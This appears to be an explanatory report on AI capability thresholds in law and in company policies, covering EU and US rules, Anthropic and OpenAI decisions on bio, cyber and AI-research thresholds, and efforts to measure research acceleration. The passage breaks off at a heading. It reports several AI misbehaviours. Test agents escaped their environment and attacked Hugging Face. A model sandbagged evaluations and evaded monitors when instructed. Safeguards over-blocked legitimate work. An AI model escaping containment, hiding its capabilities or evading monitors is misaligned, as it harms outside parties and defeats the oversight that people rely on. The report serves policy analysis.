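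Anterola and colleagues therefore don't base their proposed minimum threshold on the dollar figures. Their rule requires a developer to add safeguards once its model completes the simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed harness and a fixed budget of 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process). The budget matters because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. To avoid depending on one lucky run, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the type of interval they chose, a single success meets that requirement, so one lucky run would still trigger the rule.

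### Why there is no number for biology

The same formula applies to biological attacks in principle, but Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support a numerical estimate. Researchers can check estimates about cybercrime against records of real break-ins. Sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for researchers to measure how often people attempt them, how often they succeed or how many casualties they typically cause. Experts can estimate these figures but can't check them against real events.

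They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each stage. The formula shows why a model can be very helpful at one stage without making an attack likely. Suppose planning succeeds half the time and two later stages, which require laboratory skill, each succeed one time in a hundred. The chance of getting through all three stages is 1 in 20,000. A model that made planning certain to succeed would double that chance, but only to 1 in 10,000.

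This is less reassuring than it looks, because counting only one route through a stage understates the danger. Attackers with two independent routes, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, get through 19 per cent of the time. AI tools for biological design and laboratory automation may also weaken the barriers at the later stages.

Existing tests mostly cover the earlier stages of an attack, where models already do very well. Anterola and colleagues found no test that covers a whole attack, can still distinguish between the best models and has been checked by several groups. They describe a possible future threshold for which experts would estimate how much AI helps at each of the hardest stages, and a simulation would combine their estimates. Developers would have to act if AI raised the overall chance of a successful attack by more than a set factor, perhaps two. The expert estimates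 do not exist yet.

### Generality in European law

The EU's AI Act has special rules for "general-purpose AI models". To qualify, a model must display "significant generality" and be able to perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. The Act contains no test for either requirement, but its preamble suggests that a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data without human labelling, should qualify.

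In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission adopted a stand-in that is easier to check. It treats a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ operations and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Commission included language on the grounds that people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so a model that produces language can usually do many things.

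This rule has exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations only to transcribe speech meets the criterion because it produces text, but it does one narrow job, so the Commission does not consider it general. A model below the computing threshold can still count as general if it is unusually versatile. Models that play chess or forecast the weather do not meet the criterion however much computing power they use, because they produce the wrong type of output. For the same reason, an agent that mastered every video game would not meet it by playing games alone, although researchers have long treated that skill as a sign of generality.

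Developers can estimate training compute with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 20 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is enough to classify the model as general-purpose if it produces text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses *systemic risk*, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same number of tokens would exceed this threshold, at about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

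A developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ operations, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, based on factors such as test results and the number of users.

The number is based on a relative standard, since the Act associates systemic risk with abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That standard rises automatically as models improve, but the 10²⁵ threshold does not. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law, although the European Parliament and the member states can object.

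### California and New York

California's SB 53 covers "foundation models" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting any later fine-tuning. The law requires a foundation model to be "designed for generality of output", so its definition depends partly on what the developer intended, unlike the EU's, which depends on what a model can do.

New York's legislature first passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of killing or seriously injuring at least 100 people or causing $1 billion in damage. The governor signed it in December on the understanding that the legislature would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act drops the ban and uses California's definition of catastrophe.

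| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10²⁶ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Annual revenue above $500 million | Annual revenue above $500 million |
| Catastrophe | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
| Deadline for reporting a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
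| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Both states use computing power and revenue to decide which developers their laws cover, but let those developers write their own capability thresholds. Anterola and colleagues note that California can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, but not for failing to meet a standard shared with other companies. A company with vague thresholds therefore faces less legal risk than one with precise ones.

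California law also defines catastrophe much more broadly than OpenAI's policy does. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would be a catastrophe under California law but would not meet OpenAI's definition, although the company says its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

### For and against limits on computing power

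A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, so a regulator can know in advance which models will need attention. Capability tests can be run only once there is a model to test, and that model may already be dangerous. Training compute also means the same thing at every company. Unlike a benchmark, it doesn't saturate, and a model can't hide it by performing badly on purpose.

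The main objection to compute thresholds is that computing power is only loosely related to ability. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes about 10²⁵, well below California's threshold. Training compute also excludes the computing power a model uses to answer questions, and using more of that raised o3's score on ARC-AGI-1. A little extra training can also add a new skill, as it did for Lee and colleagues' Atari network.

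These are good reasons not to treat computing power as a measure of danger, but they are weaker objections to using it to decide who must run tests and publish a policy, which is its main role in all three laws. If a limit on computing power covers a harmless model, its developer does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and becomes more likely as training gets more efficient, so the legal limits need regular revision.

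In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist recommends that companies compare their models by *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen (Pachocki, 2026). He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would agree not to pass until they can monitor their models better. Perplexity is closer to a measure of ability than computing power is, and it would reflect gains in efficiency that a limit on computing power misses.

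But companies' figures are not directly comparable. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models are equally uncertain about a word, but one reads it as one token and the other as two, the second appears half as uncertain on the usual logarithmic scale. Measuring uncertainty per letter on the same text would correct for this difference.

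Perplexity also covers only the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an OpenAI graph on which GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same perplexity, although they were released almost three years apart. Models learned to reason at length in those years, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have missed one of the largest recent gains in ability.

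### Outside assessments of company policies

Some outside groups check whether policies contain the elements they should. METR examined twelve policies in December 2025. All twelve had some form of accountability, nine had conditions for halting the release of a model, and eight had conditions for halting development. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, an independent panel reviews companies' safety practices as a whole.

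Anterola and colleagues found that it is often difficult for an outsider to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, because companies rely on their own private tests. Outsiders could repeat a standard hacking test, but they would need access to the company's internal records to verify that its vetting and monitoring work. No existing body has the power to demand those records and enforce a minimum threshold across all companies.

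## What happened when models reached the biological and cyber thresholds

No outside body enforced a common threshold, so the companies made the first real decisions themselves. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each had to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and in 2026 OpenAI had to decide the same for hacking. In both biological cases, the company added safeguards without concluding that its model had crossed the threshold.

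### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and the more capable Claude Opus 4. Its policy required third-level safeguards, known as ASL-3, for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic explained at the time that the policy also required these safeguards for any model it had not yet determined to be "sufficiently far below" the threshold. The company therefore had to show that a model was safe enough to release without them. The chief executive and an official called the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

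Part of the evidence was an uplift trial in which people wrote plans and did no laboratory work. Participants had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and two others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic's system card, the safety report it published with the models, gives the average marks for the plans:

| Group | Average mark | Compared with internet only |
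|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 times |

The two margins are wide enough that, at their extremes, the true ratio for Opus 4 could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. Someone with a good plan would also still have much to do before they had a weapon.

Anthropic released Sonnet 4 under its second level of safeguards and Opus 4 under the third (ASL-3), though it said it still didn't know whether Opus 4 needed the third. The new protections included software that checks conversations as they happen and blocks dangerous ones, followed by slower, more powerful checks. Anthropic exempted some users from the blocking. It also had to protect the model's weights from sophisticated criminals and other non-state attackers. The company had started this work early. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*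 (2025), its previous model did not need ASL-3, but it expected that one of the next few might.

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May, eight days before the release, and no longer required ASL-3 security to withstand sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that handle the weights. A forum post from the day of the release, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, criticised the company for removing a 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

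### Ruling a threshold out

Anthropic's decision followed from how developers use easy tests. A low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a high score is only weak evidence that it has one. Suppose experts agree that anyone able to coach a novice through dangerous laboratory work could answer at least 80 of 100 basic questions. A model that answers 40 correctly is not a capable coach. One that answers 85 might be, or it might only be good at answering exam questions.

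Once every new model answers more than 80 questions, the result is always "cannot rule out", and the developer needs a harder test. An uplift trial measures more directly how much a model helps people, but it can rule out a dangerous level of uplift only if the top of its margin of error is below that level. With groups as small as Anthropic's, the margin will often be too wide.

Both companies instead added the safeguards as if the model had crossed the threshold, which is usually quicker than running a larger trial. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about a catastrophe, but it gives a company less reason to find out how dangerous the model is, because the answer would change little unless the model is near the next threshold.

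### ChatGPT agent

In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs. In the *ChatGPT agent system card*, OpenAI said it would treat the model as High in biology and chemistry, although it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. Under OpenAI's framework, a committee of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

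*ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an independent analysis, reports that the agent scored about as well on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests as earlier models such as o3, which OpenAI had not treated as High. It also notes that OpenAI was relying on safeguards for the first time to argue that a model was safe, having previously argued that its models lacked dangerous abilities.

OpenAI had published an uplift trial of its own in January 2024, using GPT-4. It gave 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students tasks related to making a biological threat. Access to the model raised the biologists' accuracy by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant. Those figures can't be compared directly with Anthropic's ratios, and GPT-4 was a much weaker model than ChatGPT agent.

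In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised the precautionary rating as a model for other developers. OpenAI later treated GPT-5's main reasoning model as High in biology too, according to its report on that model. This was to be expected, because once tests can't rule out High capability in one model, they are unlikely to rule it out in a more capable successor.

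OpenAI had loosened its framework three months before the agent's release. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously promised not to release any model with more than a "medium" risk, and would now consider releasing even one with a critical risk if a rival had already released something similar. Dropping the earlier promise was a smaller change than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards. OpenAI could have argued under either version that a High model with good safeguards was safe enough to release. The provision about rivals was a clearer concession because it lets one company's standards depend on another's.

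### High ratings for hacking

OpenAI reached the High level for cybersecurity more gradually. By December 2025 it was planning as though new models could be High (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*, Bloomberg Government). It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026, and later gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating. A High rating required safeguards before release but not during development.

In July 2026, however, harm came from a model still in development. OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model responsible because it had underestimated what the model could do. The company had not yet rated any model Critical, so the attack came from a model below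 the level at which the framework would have required safeguards during development.

### "We cannot rule out"

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical level. Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company had concluded the previous night that "we cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

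It takes some care to separate the effects of the threshold from those of the Hugging Face attack, since OpenAI was responding to both at once. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, and its later announcement about Astra allow a rough division:

| Measure | Main cause |
|---|---|
| Two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the latest models meant for release | The attack |
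| Monitoring of reinforcement learning and tests with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | The attack |
| Monitoring of all other use of Astra with tools | The threshold |
| Strictest security for work with Astra, and a pause for work that did not yet meet it | The threshold |
| Limited access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities | The threshold |

OpenAI estimated that monitoring added about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity. Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The company also held back its largest planned training run and restarted it on 28 August.

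### The Critical rating

On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. It had first tested Astra on ExploitBench, a benchmark of known software flaws. Astra scored 100 per cent, but the result was of limited use because Astra might have read about the flaws in training. OpenAI then assembled 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system, and turned them into working attacks.

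This is strong evidence of ability, but it doesn't clearly meet the threshold, which requires such results in "many" critical systems. That wording is vague, and OpenAI could have argued that one browser and one operating system were not enough. Instead, it chose the more cautious reading, against its own commercial interest.

An outside evaluator found large gains as well. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on real software and hardware:

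| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Since neither model solved any of the elite tasks, this test still has room to measure later models, unlike ExploitBench.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. It judged that the safeguards now reduced the risk enough, partly because Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with attacks, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. At first, only a small group of testers could use its advanced hacking abilities. For other users, the safeguards might wrongly block legitimate work, including work unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

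OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports that when researchers told Astra to underperform on tests without being caught, it could. OpenAI did not report that Astra had done this uninstructed. But a low score rules out an ability only if the model was trying, and evaluators can be less confident of that when the model can hide a lack of effort. The same report says Astra could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when told to, which matters because monitoring was one of the safeguards that justified the release.

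### The British test

The UK government's AI Security Institute later tested Astra on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences. The institute had not planted a way in, so a model had to find one that the designers did not know about. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every completed run, but GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

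These conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists the main reservations: the safeguards were off, no security staff were watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show that a member of the public could use Astra to break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards is still right when judging a capability threshold, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, and safeguards are supposed to be the response when a model reaches it. The missing defenders and the setup error are better reasons for caution about the result.

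Even so, the result supports OpenAI's rating. The second route to Critical is a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, and Zero Energy comes much closer to that than a list of known flaws does. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded that organisations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

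### Anthropic's restriction without a threshold

Anthropic had no cyber threshold when it restricted a model over its hacking ability, four months before OpenAI's first warning about Astra. In its 2025 policy, it had put off setting one and said only that it would consider limiting or phasing access to models with advanced hacking skills. It dropped the cyber category in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented that version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The company now relies more on regular risk reports, some of which outsiders review.

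In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. That month, the AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the Institute's earlier and easier simulated attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. (Anterola and colleagues used a success rate of six in ten to estimate expected harm.) Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

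OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon performed about as well in the institute's tests, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI had a written threshold, rated its models of that period High, and released them with safeguards. Anthropic withheld a model of similar ability from the public without having a threshold, so a threshold was evidently not necessary for caution. But Anthropic could lift the restriction at any time without breaking its policy, and outsiders had no stated standard to judge it by.

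### The rewriting of OpenAI's framework

In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of how it managed the most serious risks. On 18 August, 11 days after the warning about Astra, it announced that it would revise the framework. It wanted the framework to cover training as well as release, because the Hugging Face attack had happened before any release.

The revision took longer than the decision about Astra. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document why a major training run is safe before continuing it, and said a framework to codify this was still in progress. By November the company was describing its safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to public release, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. This approach depends less on detecting when a model crosses a threshold.

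The people applying the framework had changed too. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) recounts that OpenAI denied this and said specialists in each area now reported to its head of safety. Nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle different risks. That might bring more expertise to each decision, but it leaves no single team responsible for the whole assessment.

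### Did the thresholds work or bend?

Several facts support the view that the thresholds worked. Anthropic prepared ASL-3 before it had a model that needed it, which is the purpose of an advance warning. OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra within a day, paused work that did not meet the new requirements, and accepted a rating that cost it money. It also judged Astra by the Critical definition it had published in April 2025, although it was already planning to revise the framework and could have rewritten the definition first.

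Critics can answer that these policies never bind the companies for long, because the companies kept changing them as their models approached the thresholds. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before applying it, and later dropped its promise to pause and its cyber category. OpenAI relaxed its conditions for release in April 2025, shortly before its first High rating. By July 2026, Anthropic had published nine versions of its policy in less than three years, five of them in 2026.

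To judge which view is right, it helps to ask whether a revision allowed something that the earlier text would have prevented. Counting revisions doesn't settle the question, because some of them made the rules stricter. Anthropic's change to ASL-3 security allowed something new if the company's protection against insiders did not yet meet the old standard, but outsiders can't check whether it did. Removing the promise to pause clearly gave Anthropic more freedom. OpenAI's August 2026 changes mostly made its rules stricter, by extending monitoring to models below Critical.

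The biological and cyber thresholds led to real safeguards, so they were not only for show, but they were much less effective at stopping a release. The developers of Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra released them after judging their own safeguards to be good enough. OpenAI's original 2023 framework, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, also limited release according to the level of risk. Under it, the company could have reached the same decision about Astra by judging that the safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to medium. Under both versions, release depended on how well the safeguards worked, and OpenAI had not specified how well they had to work.

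## Thresholds on how fast AI speeds up its own research

The biological and cyber thresholds are mainly about what outsiders could do with a model. A developer can also use a model to help build its successor. If each model speeds up the next, the developer's tests and safeguards could fall behind within months. Anthropic has repeatedly revised its thresholds for autonomous AI since 2023. In November 2026 it declared the latest one met, citing the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

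### From self-replication to AI research

The 2023 version of Anthropic's policy tested for autonomous replication and adaptation, which is roughly a model's ability to survive without human help, for example by copying itself to new computers and finding the money to pay for them. This threshold had a plain pass mark of 50 per cent. In October 2024 Anthropic turned it into a "checkpoint", which would prompt more tests and faster preparation but not automatically require stricter safeguards. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it had first chosen, called for the stricter safeguards.

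The same revision added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. Anthropic feared that such models could bring advances too fast for anyone to evaluate. It also thought skill at AI research might be an early sign that models could soon automate research in other fields. In March 2025 the company split this threshold into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically speeding up progress.

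Anthropic had found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, so its February 2026 rewrite of the policy instead describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make at each threshold. The AI research threshold no longer mentions an entry-level researcher and now refers to AI that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

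In its first risk report under the new policy, Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. In May METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but judged the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI could speed up research before automating all of it.

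Anthropic reworded the threshold in April and again in July, when it settled how to treat a case in which a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress but help from AI keeps it at the usual level. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been without that help. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because progress might continue at the same speed. It wants to catch the onset of recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate, and admits that this "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its policy page, last updated on 2 December 2026, still lists the July text, version 3.4, as the newest.

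### Replacing the staff or doubling the pace

A model meets Anthropic's current threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. Anthropic will also consider the threshold met if overall AI progress accelerates dramatically, even with people still doing part of the work.

For that, Anthropic must observe or expect twice the normal rate of progress. It compares the rate with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. Anthropic doesn't have to prove that AI caused the doubling, which makes this part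 of the test fairly cautious.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a developer normally triples its computing power each year and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

Doubling the productivity of researchers achieves much less. They improve the algorithms, but faster research doesn't by itself make the company's computing power grow faster. They also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, a standard economic model gives

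speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the labour therefore makes algorithms improve only √2, or 1.41, times as fast. Efficiency rises by a factor of 3^1.41 = 4.7 over the year, and the total gain is 3 × 4.7, or about 14. The table extends this calculation, with computing power still tripling every year:

| Researchers' speed-up | Gain from algorithms in a year | Total gain | Pace of progress |
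|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 | Normal |
| 2 times | 4.7 | 14 | 1.2 times normal |
| 4 times | 9 | 27 | 1.5 times normal |
| 9 times | 27 | 81 | 2 times normal |

Cotra (2026) uses a similar model in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* and estimates that researchers must work roughly four to nine times as fast to double the overall pace. She thinks the figure rises to perhaps ten once the faster pace has lasted several months, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

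Large increases in output can thus leave a company well short of the threshold. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that this implies a more than twofold speed-up for researchers, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues disagree. In the table, a twofold speed-up raises the pace by only a fifth. According to Cotra, Anthropic's staff informally estimated that internal models gave them about a 12-fold speed-up, which would be enough to reach the threshold. But METR's earlier work suggests that people are poor judges of such speed-ups.

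### Time horizons

To apply a pace threshold, a company needs a scale on which to measure progress. METR uses the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half of the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person needs, which may be very different from how long the model takes. METR has people and models attempt the same tasks, then fits an S-shaped logistic curve to each model's successes and failures:

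chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−b × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose a model has a horizon of eight hours and b is 0.6. A two-hour task is two halvings shorter than the horizon, so the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.2)), or 77 per cent. On a 32-hour task its chance is 23 per cent. Its chance reaches 80 per cent only on tasks of about 1.6 hours or less, so an eight-hour horizon does not mean an employer can rely on the model for eight-hour tasks.

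Progress on this scale is measured by how long the horizon takes to double. If that time falls from six months to three, the pace has doubled. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

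### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 on it in June 2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026. A plain average of benchmark scores would not work, because old and new models have rarely taken the same tests. Examiners have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers, and they solve it with *item response theory*, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. In the same way, the index estimates an ability C for each model and a difficulty D for each benchmark:

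expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

The parameter *a* sets how sharply a benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *a* is 0.1 and the difficulty is 150, a model with an ability of 150 should score 50 per cent and one with 160 should score 73 per cent. On an easier benchmark with a difficulty of 130, the same two models should score 88 and 95 per cent. The easier benchmark is close to saturation and separates them by only 7 points, but it still helps to compare them with older models tested on it.

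A company can then draw one line through the scores of its models up to some date and another through the later ones, and divide the slopes. When Anthropic did this for Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, using its own version of the index, it tried several dates for the break. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year:

acceleration = 28.8 ÷ 15.5 = 1.86

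With the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4, an acceleration of about 4.3-fold. The same models can therefore show a pace just below the threshold or far above it, depending on where the break is placed. The higher figure is much less reliable, because only about two months separated Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview.

The shape of the trend also matters, because on a curve the pace keeps changing and there is no single earlier rate to double. To test whether AI progress has accelerated, Epoch AI compared seven shapes, including a straight line, a line with a single break and several curves.

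### Progress that is harder to measure

Kinniment and colleagues warn in their full title that abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure". Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. Longer tasks can still distinguish between models, but METR has to estimate how long some of these tasks would take a person.

Much of AI research also has no answer that a computer can check. METR therefore added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter for the threshold because a model that writes excellent code but cannot judge which experiment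 is worth running leaves that decision to people. However, a person has to score much of this work, so testing is slower and the results are easier to dispute.

Direct experiments have become difficult for other reasons. METR had been asking software developers to do some tasks with AI and some without, to measure how much AI speeds them up. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Those who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment now tends to underestimate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have changed who volunteered, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

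### From "less than a factor of 2" to 1.97

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rated the risk from automated research as low and said that the company's models did not meet the threshold. Leading indicators suggested an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed its models had since become a key reason the faster pace continued.

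The company was less sure of its conclusion than before. According to Webull, it said its most concrete task-based evaluations were beginning to saturate. It also had an internal model, which it called Model 2, that was stronger than its best public one and that it did not plan to release (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026), so a trend based only on public models would have left it out.

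METR examined the report and the underlying data, and published its findings on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but called it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". Zinner adds that METR believed the public report understated the acceleration, and calculated from figures in the private version that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. That is less than 2, but few readers of the public report would have guessed it was so close. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

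METR's wider study covered the period up to October. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on it, interviewed around 15 employees, and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment from Anthropic. Its main calculation compares progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index:

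| Analysis | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The figure is lower when other developers' models are included, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations from METR. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

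These estimates can't show whether the acceleration was slightly above or below 2. They also compare the recent pace with the average of an earlier period, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained progress before AI helped much. For example, if the earlier pace averaged 15 points a year and its fastest sustained rate was 18, a recent pace of 28.5 would be an acceleration of 1.9 by METR's comparison and 1.6 by the policy's.

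METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic removed what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) calls "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is a difficulty with pace thresholds, because the best evidence of how a company speeds up its research may also show competitors how to do it.

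Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the redacted material. The public figures cover too wide a range to establish her conclusion on their own, but the policy strengthens her case by allowing Anthropic to count the progress it expects.

### A threshold met on expectation

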